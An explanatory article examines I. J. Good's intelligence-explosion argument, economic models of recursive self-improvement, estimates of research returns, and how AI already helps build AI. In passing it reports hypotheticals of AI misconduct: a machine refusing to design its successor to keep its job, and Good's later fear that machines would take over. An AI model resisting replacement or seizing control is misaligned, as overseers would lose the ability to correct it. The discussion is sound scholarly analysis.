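# The Intelligence Explosion and Whether Self-Improving AI Would Remain a Single Agent

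## What did I. J. Good argue?

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by machines improving the design of machines. The phrase comes from Irving John Good (1916–2009), a British mathematician who worked on German ciphers with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and later became a professor of statistics at Virginia Tech. Good set out the idea in a report for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959); a book chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962); and a long paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Later writers mostly quote one paragraph of the 1965 paper, but some of the passages that get much less attention fit badly with the common picture of a self-improving AI as one mind with one goal.

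The process behind an intelligence explosion is called recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps with the next round. The loop can run without any program altering itself. For example, one AI model might write the training software for the model that replaces it, and the replacement might then do the same. The "self" in the name can therefore mislead. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, writes of software capable of improving itself, which suggests a single program rewriting its own code. The successor is the system that comes out of a round, whether it is a new machine or the old one changed.

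### The argument of 1965

Most of the 1965 paper is about other things, chiefly memory, meaning and how groups of neurons might store concepts. The famous argument takes up three sentences near the start. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
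3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. (People designed the first one, and it outdoes people at design.)
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

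The argument depends most on step 4, which has the least support. Good does not say how much better each new machine would be than the one before, or how long each round would take. A note in his 1962 chapter explains that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had yet happened in any science. This definition allows for the growth to level off later.

Good also discussed how people might reach step 1. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, so human ability would not be a natural stopping point. In his 1962 chapter, the main problem is to build a machine with only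 the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good gave no calculation for either the doubling or the small percentage. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a limit, but thought this unlikely.

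The condition in step 5 is strange because people need not know how to control the machine, as long as it is willing to tell them. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote the paragraph often omit this clause. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998, Good had changed his mind. In a biographical note for a computing society award that year, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition makes it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy of the note.

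Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century. These errors suggest that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they are much weaker evidence against his argument, which is about what happens once such a machine exists.

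### A machine improved "out of all recognition"

A machine able to design its own replacement might not want to be replaced. Good took this worry from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think the refusal would matter much, because even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". The 1962 chapter gives the same reply with a plainer example, in which the selfish machine improves itself by becoming larger.

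Both replies are about adding things. A machine could double its hardware many times and still work by the same method, so new equipment alone is a fairly weak sort of transformation. Good goes further in the introduction to the 1965 paper, where he writes that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Here the method itself may change, and with it the architecture, meaning how a system is organised: its components, how they connect, how it learns and where it runs.

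Good's guesses about the first ultraintelligent machine were largely right. He expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells, and to be "ultraparallel", with many units working at once. He put the human cortex at about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. He thought computers would probably become about a million times faster than the brain, but that speed alone would probably not make up for how many things the brain does at the same time. The machine would learn from reward and correction, much as a child does, through small changes in the strengths of its artificial synapses, the connections between units. It would also have the use of an ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system.

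Much of this has a counterpart in a present-day AI model. The strengths of the connections correspond to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold most of what the model has learned. A scaffold, also called a harness, is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop, so that it can work in steps and use the result of each step in the next. Good's attached computer and retrieval system are a rough forerunner of the scaffold. A copy is one running instance of a model. Many copies can run from the same weights at once, each with its own task and record of what has happened so far.

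Saying that an AI has "improved itself" can refer to different changes. New weights may change what a model knows and how it reasons. A new scaffold changes what it can do with the same weights. Extra copies increase how much work can be done without changing the individual copies. Good's "new equipment" could mean any of these three, or more chips.

### One machine or several

In the 1962 chapter, Good thought it would be economical for several of these machines to communicate so well that they could act as one. Human committees rely on speech, which is slow, but the machines would work out their own method of communicating and would presumably organise themselves in a hierarchy. With tight enough communication, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He also blurred the boundary between the main machines and the low-grade robots that would do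 the physical work, since the robots' "brains" would probably sit in the main machines, in constant contact with the bodies.

Good wanted there to be eventually only one such oracle, under the control of the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. He was not worried about America and Russia building the first two, because he thought the machines would hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite link, and "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government.

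The tone is playful, but the two halves of the passage conflict. If the number of machines were only a matter of definition, it could not affect whether there is a war. In the second half, Good fears that separate machines might have different goals, and a faster link between them would not by itself remove that danger. Two machines could exchange everything they know and still disagree about what to do. The summit can end as he hopes only if machines built by rival states prefer merging to competing, and he gives no argument for that beyond the word "presumably".

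An agent is a system whose behaviour is usefully explained as choosing actions to reach goals. This definition does not require feelings, and Good made a similar point. Some people said that machines could not have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. Good replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and added that machines might feel pleasure and pain after all.

The standard theory of how an ideal agent chooses is expected utility. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good the outcome is. For each action it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads there, and adds up the results:

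expected utility of an action = sum of (probability of outcome × utility of outcome)

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one action has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and otherwise yields nothing, while another has an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 20. Their expected utilities are 9 and 5, so the agent picks the first. Good knew the theory well and mentions it in the 1965 paper as a principle of rationality. He adds that a real reasoner also has to account for the effort of handling information and thinking, a qualification that later discussions sometimes omit.

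People commonly picture a superintelligent AI as a single agent, with one set of goals, one set of beliefs and one place where decisions are made. This goes beyond Good's argument. His linked machines might come to share all three, or they might share a lot of information and nothing else.

### From Good's 1959 report to "seed AI"

Turing warned about machines cleverer than people before Good did. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) discusses Good's paper alongside Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do, and that even if people kept it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled. Turing's passage describes a machine cleverer than its makers, but not one that goes on to design still cleverer machines.

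Good described the loop in his IBM report, which grew out of a lecture on the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn to recognise shapes. Near the end, Good supposed that someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars. That machine could then design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He thought that whether this led to utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also expected the change to be abrupt. No mechanical brain would be much use until it came near a critical size, and after that there would soon be a great many very good ones. He therefore valued early work on simulating intelligence with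 ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Earlier in the report, Good comes close to a general definition of self-improvement. He says that an organisation with an aim learns if it changes its procedure in response to experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of making these changes is itself a procedure, of type II, and a system that improves that method is doing type II learning, "and so on".

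Ray Solomonoff, a researcher on how machines can generalise from data, turned the idea into a timetable. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) listed a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement as one of six future milestones, and gave equations in which progress later becomes infinite in a finite time. He acknowledged that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields but had not found good rules of thumb for itself. He also saw why copies would matter. Training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but training the next would be very cheap because the contents of the first machine's memory could be transferred to it. In an afterthought, he offered a motto to the effect that two experts sharing one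 head are worth more than two sharing a room, and so favoured a larger machine over a greater number of machines.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous as "the Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) forecast superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and quoted Good's paragraph. Vinge complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would not be humanity's tool. The complaint is fair as a reading of the paragraph but less fair to Good, who had written of extermination in 1959. Vinge went further than Good on whether there would be one mind or many. He thought that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence, and that pieces of a mind might be copied and merged, with the self growing or shrinking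 to fit the problem. He also wondered whether the bandwidth of a connection might distinguish self from other, which is close to Good's remark about tight communication.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, brought the focus back to a single system. His term "seed AI" means an AI that can understand and modify its own architecture, at first with a great deal of help from its programmers and later with less. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, lists "recursive self-enhancement", added hardware, and the speed of transistors compared with neurons among the reasons why AIs might pass the human level very quickly and by a wide margin. This work did much to shape the image of one program rewriting itself. Good's texts are less definite on this point. In his 1965 paper, machines design other machines, and a machine improves itself only if it refuses to design others.

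Good made three claims in his papers. First, once machines are better than people at designing machines, machine intelligence will grow far faster than it did when people designed them. Second, this growth will change the machines so much that nobody can predict the later ones from the first. Third, closely linked machines may count as one machine or several, depending only on definition.

A person can accept any of these and reject the others. An explosion could come entirely from larger versions of a familiar design, or it could involve the AIs of many rival companies that never merge. The usual story, in which a single agent rewrites itself to pursue one goal more effectively, assumes that an explosion happens, that the goal stays the same through the redesign, and that the improving system is one agent however someone chooses to count.

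## Does Good's conclusion follow, and how fast could the growth be?

Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Suppose an ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, but that successor designs one only 5% better, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion needs the further premise that the improvements do not shrink too quickly from one machine to the next. For the explosion to be fast, each machine must also not take too long to design its successor.

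### The missing premise

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the premise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at the human level or above, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
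2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest in going on, or people actively preventing it.

Premise 3 is Good's explosion, which Chalmers supports by assuming that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and 25 such rounds would multiply intelligence by nearly 11.

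Chalmers knew that returns might diminish, but he thought the opposite more likely, because fairly small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Turing came up with the computer, while an average person would have come up with nothing important. But this example covers only one point on the scale of ability, and the assumption that returns don't diminish has to hold at every round of self-improvement. Turing was also lucky to work before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. Someone equally gifted who entered the field today would probably advance it much less.

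In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it rests on growth assumptions with too little support. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an outline of his paper, he thinks such a strong claim needs a great deal of evidence and deserves very low credence until someone provides it.

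One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. In drug research, a standard example, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad expects the same pattern in AI. Even a slow decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

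The decline in drug research is real, but a new drug does not increase the number or productivity of chemists, whereas a better AI can increase the amount or productivity of labour in AI research. Rising difficulty alone therefore does not settle whether Good's conclusion follows. It has to be compared with the growth in research labour, and both compound.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, since a process can run no faster than its slowest part allows. If AI did 90% of the work of building a new model instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times faster. This is a good objection if a fixed part of the work stays slow. It is weaker if the slow part keeps shrinking as AI learns to do more of it, so the speed of automation matters.

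Neither objection shows that an explosion is impossible. They do show that Good had no right to the word "unquestionably".

### The standard equation

Most mathematical models reduce the dispute to one number. Let A stand for how capable an AI system is, leaving aside for now how anyone would measure that, and suppose that A grows at a speed that depends on its present size:

growth rate of A = k × A^r

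The growth rate here is the amount A gains per unit of time, not a percentage. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly A affects its own growth rate. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the growth rate, and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, doubling A less than doubles the growth rate, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is more than 1, doubling A more than doubles the growth rate.

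If k = 1 and A starts at 1, then A at time t is (1 + t/2)² for r = 0.5, e^t for r = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for r = 1.5.

| Time | A when r = 0.5 | A when r = 1 | A when r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |

At time 1 the three values are still within a factor of two of one another. The curve for r = 1.5 has a vertical asymptote at time 2, which mathematicians call a singularity, so A passes every finite level before then. Its first doubling takes about 0.59 units of time and each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units.

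The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to reach the asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that something missing from the model must take over before then. A curve with an asymptote might still fit a stretch of AI progress, just as exponential growth fits the early spread of a disease that eventually runs out of people to infect. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, likewise expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape well before any singularity. They add that nobody knows when those frictions would begin to matter for automated AI research.

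### Where r comes from

The equation is only as good as the reasons for choosing a value of r. Many recent papers start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In this model A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) sets how productive they are.

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and measures how well research can run in parallel. People who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and need coordinating, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5.

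The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is what worries Thorstad. If β is 0.5, then once technology is four times better, the same researchers improve it by only half as large a percentage each year as they did at the start.

With a fixed number of human researchers, L is constant and r is 1 − β. Since β is greater than zero, r is below 1 and progress is slower than exponential.

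Now let AI do the research. The amount of research labour is the amount of compute, C, multiplied by how much work each unit of compute can do. If A measures that efficiency, then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β)

and adding the exponents of A gives r = 1 + λ − β. With compute constant, r is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Growth then speeds up if the extra AI labour, after the loss from duplicated work, more than makes up for the growing difficulty of ideas.

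The three columns of the table could all describe the same field of research, with β = 0.5. A fixed human workforce gives r = 0.5. If AI supplies the labour and λ is 0.5, r rises to 1. If AI copies can work in parallel with no loss, λ is 1 and r is 1.5. Whether Good was right would then depend partly on how often a million AI researchers repeat each other's experiments.

### Improvement comes in rounds

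Ord argues that the standard equation, which describes feedback with an exponent, has misled people. In that equation, growth faster than exponential always leads to an asymptote, but other equations for feedback allow such growth without one.

Suppose the growth rate of A is any function f(A) that stays above zero. A small increase in A takes a time equal to the size of the increase divided by the growth rate, so the time A needs to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. If that integral is finite, there is an asymptote. For f(A) = A × log(A) it is infinite, although growth is still faster than any exponential. Starting from 10, A would reach about 520 at time 1 and about 24 million at time 2, and it would keep growing forever without becoming infinite at any finite time. A might grow like this if it counted AI researchers and each one became slightly more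 productive as the others' work gave it more to learn from. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids infinity. Still, few functions grow fast enough to beat every exponential but slowly enough to avoid an asymptote, and Ord would have treated them as a footnote if there were nothing more to say about them.

Ord's larger objection is that equations of this kind treat improvement as continuous, when it happens in steps. When a microphone picks up its own speaker, the sound gets louder in steps too short to hear, because each increase has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before the next can begin. In AI development, a step can last months or years, because someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute to the next one. The generation time is how long one round of improvement takes.

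The mathematics changes a great deal if growth comes in steps. If A starts at 1 and its growth rate is A², the continuous equation reaches infinity at time 1. If A instead gains A² once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any number of years, because a finite number of finite gains always has a finite sum.

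An asymptote therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds have to get shorter. Ord proves that, when A improves in rounds, there is an asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner has to complete infinitely many ever-shorter stretches.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total, so that A eventually passes every level.

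For there to be an asymptote, the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, more than 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. If they last 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many rounds take less than 20 months.

Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. Despite its absurdly large improvements, the first loop never reaches an asymptote, while the second does. Doubling times can hide this, because they can fall towards zero just because each round achieves more, even if the rounds get no shorter.

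Solomonoff's 1985 model satisfies both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI researchers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then half a year, then a quarter. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, found in 1999 and 2003 that speed need not double each generation for this to happen. It can grow with the square of the number of generations, but growth in proportion to that number is too slow. The lengths of the rounds in these two cases form the same two series as above.

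If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, growth matches Solomonoff's original model for the first 3.75 years. The speed doubles four times in that period, reaching 16 times its original level, and then doubles every three months. At year 4, when the speed in the original model becomes infinite, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are 512 times as fast as at the start.

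It seems very likely that there is some minimum time for each round of improvement. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades, finding a better way to train models might take months, and writing a better scaffold might take seconds. The faster improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold around the same model will probably run out of useful changes soon.

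For these reasons, Ord thinks the default form of an explosion is growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. In his sketch of how it might go, human researchers produce exponential progress at first. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and progress speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its floor, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, assuming each round improves A by about the same percentage. Progress finally levels off as A approaches some ceiling.

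This result weakens predictions of a singularity much more than predictions of danger. Computers that became 16 times faster every year would still be startling. Ord says that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, society would have to absorb a decade of progress each year.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Economists have tried to find out which side of the threshold AI research is on. Most of them use r for the ratio λ/β, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles, rather than for the exponent in the growth equation. The threshold is 1 for both, since λ/β is greater than 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β is, but their values can differ. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.5 and the ratio is 2. To avoid confusion, λ/β is called the "returns ratio" here.

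*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, summarises an early estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They asked what would happen if AI could do all AI research but compute stayed constant, so that every improvement had to come from software. They compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown in several areas of machine learning and computer science. Software had probably improved faster, which implies a ratio above 1.

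In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden lowered the estimate to allow for limited compute, raised it to allow for AI becoming smarter, and arrived at a median of 1.2. The economist Karthik Tadepalli made a new estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and compared it with earlier ones, including those by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

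| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of computing | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

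Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges include values below 1. The rows are less independent than they look, because Eth, Davidson and Houlden relied heavily on the work of Erdil and colleagues.

A ratio slightly above 1 would produce a gentle acceleration. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before, where α (alpha) accounts for research needing compute as well as labour, and the returns ratio becomes λα/β. If λα is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2, their median. Each doubling then takes about 93% as long as the one before, and software has to become about a thousand times better before the doubling time halves.

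Much of the speed in their forecast comes instead from the jump when AI takes over the research. They guess that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Overall, they give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

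Tadepalli objects to describing AI labour by a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Both must improve fast enough for an explosion. The tasks that still need people would limit the pace of research if only efficiency improved, and the same compute would have to cover more and more tasks if only capability improved.

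This answers part of Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always need people, but an explosion can still happen if the share of those tasks shrinks quickly enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth when automation advances fast enough.

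Capability seems to be improving more than fast enough. Tadepalli measures it with data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Since 2023, this length has doubled about every 131 days. He calculates that each doubling automates around 60% of the work that still needs people, and he attributes a little under half of the trend to software. The margin is narrower for efficiency, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the research staff behind it has grown about 2.4-fold, giving the ratio of 1.07.

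He then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Better data would help only partly. Ord points out that if the shape of the function f(A) is unknown, no measurement over a limited period can settle whether an asymptote lies ahead, because weak returns now could give way to strong returns later, or the reverse. The existing estimates also come from years in which staff and technology both grew fairly steadily, and an explosion would by definition end that pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research outside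 such steady growth as one of the tasks that remain. A ratio of 1.07 or 1.2 is therefore decent evidence that an explosion is possible, but it tells us little about how far the explosion would go.

### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

Automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. If an AI company gained a million of them but had no more chips than before, most might spend their time waiting for experiments. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models how far AI can speed up research in different fields, and he lists three things that matter most: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

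Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing better experiments, and an explosion needs only λ greater than β, as before. If it is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

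Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by using far more compute per employee. A simple reading of this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers easy to substitute for each other. But the largest models also grew enormously, so experiments close to their size became more expensive relative to pay. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, the elasticity came out at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

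Neither number deserves much confidence. There are only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. The paper had no direct figures for research compute, so it assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. It acknowledges that this could badly distort the estimate based on large experiments, because it implies that the number of such experiments never changed. The more optimistic estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated, and a different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the pessimistic side of 1.

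Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more of them. This works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if they need experiments close to the size of the best current model, because a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for the experiment and the model by the same proportion. The disagreement therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which Whitfill and Wu treat as constant. If AI researchers became steadily better at predicting large training runs from tiny ones, the compute shortage would ease even without new chips.

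More chips would ease it as well. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* (2025) considers three loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds more chip factories. It gives software alone about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration, chip technology about 65%, and chip production about 80%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combined the sectors in one model and added an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, complete automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

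That simulation is somewhat less persuasive once generation times are taken into account. The loops most likely to keep accelerating involve factories, which take years to build. Software can improve much faster, but a shortage of experiments would also hold it back the most. On the present evidence, a software explosion that starts quickly and then slows for lack of compute looks at least as plausible as one that continues to the limits of software.

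### Faster research and greater intelligence

Good predicted that human intelligence would be "left far behind", but the models mostly describe growth in the number of AI researchers rather than in their intelligence. In the version of Jones's equation with AI labour, A is efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of compute can do. If A rises without limit, the result is an unlimited supply of researchers of the original quality, which Ord calls a labour explosion. He thinks this may still give a lower bound on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

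Economists have good reason to prefer efficiency, because nobody knows how to put numbers on intelligence. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual Elo scale. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, and those odds have grown exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one, so the question of whether chess programs have improved exponentially may have no answer. Ord's test for an asymptote still works after such a change of scale, because when a quantity grows without limit, its logarithm does too.

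Growth that is infinite on one measure can be finite on another. If an AI is measured by how long it works before making a mistake, its score becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, even though it has only reached 100% accuracy on a certain kind of task. METR's measure has a similar weakness. An AI with an infinite score could do everything on the test and still be poor at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas. Unlimited efficiency might also do little for skills that are hard to train because nobody can check the answers automatically.

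Davidson and Houlden use a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to estimate how much gains in efficiency would raise intelligence. He thinks that a million-fold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as though they were extra chips, might give 1,000 times as many AI copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. Starting from 30,000 AIs at the level of top human experts, this would produce 30 million, each about three times as far above a top expert as the top expert is above an ordinary one. If he is right, human intelligence would indeed be far behind. But most of the careful measurement concerns how quickly research makes AI more efficient. Good's conclusion also depends on how much more intelligent those efficiency gains make AI, and the evidence for that is mainly one person's estimate.

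## Which parts of AI does AI already improve?

As of late 2026, AI helps improve every layer of an AI system, from prompts and scaffolds down to chips. It contributes most where a computer can check the result quickly, as with code, and least to deciding what to work on. People still choose the goals, allocate compute and judge whether a new model is better than the last.

Genewein and colleagues divide recursive self-improvement into three kinds, by analogy with how humans became more capable. "Genetic" improvement changes designs, such as program code, neural networks and chip layouts. "Memetic" improvement adds to the data and tools that later systems can use, much as people inherit textbooks. "Cooperative" improvement comes from division of labour, which saves effort that a group can use to support more members and more specialists. They give the example of Einstein, who could not have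 derived general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, however many textbooks he owned.

### Better designs

Prompts and scaffolds are the easiest designs to change, because an agent can edit a text file or ordinary code and test the result within minutes. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems that do this and finds that most soon stop improving. For example, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, levels off after a few rounds. Improving an answer also doesn't change the system itself, so *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as a lasting improvement only if it alters something the system will use again, such as its weights or scaffold. Some agents now make lasting changes to their own scaffolds, but people supply the tests that determine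 which changes are kept.

AI also writes much of the code that trains new models and runs experiments on them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents write research code, monitor training runs and fix broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Models have also become good at reproducing published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Researchers still decide which ideas to pursue and which results to use in a large training run.

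Researchers were automating the design of neural networks before today's language models existed. In neural architecture search, a program tries many arrangements of a network's parts and keeps those that perform well. People normally choose the parts and the measure of success, so the search can miss anything they left out. Genewein and colleagues note, however, that most gains in the efficiency of AI software have come from many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. An AI that supplied only small changes could therefore still account for a good part of the progress.

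AI helps chip engineers arrange components and simplify circuits. Engineers check the designs, companies decide what to order, and factories make the chips. AI can shorten the design stage a great deal without much reducing the wait for the factory.

### Data and tools that accumulate

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model itself keeps nothing from one task to the next. An agent can work around this by saving notes, working programs and new tools outside the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and revises its own tools while fixing a software bug. An agent can use a saved tool immediately, and so can any other agent with access to it.

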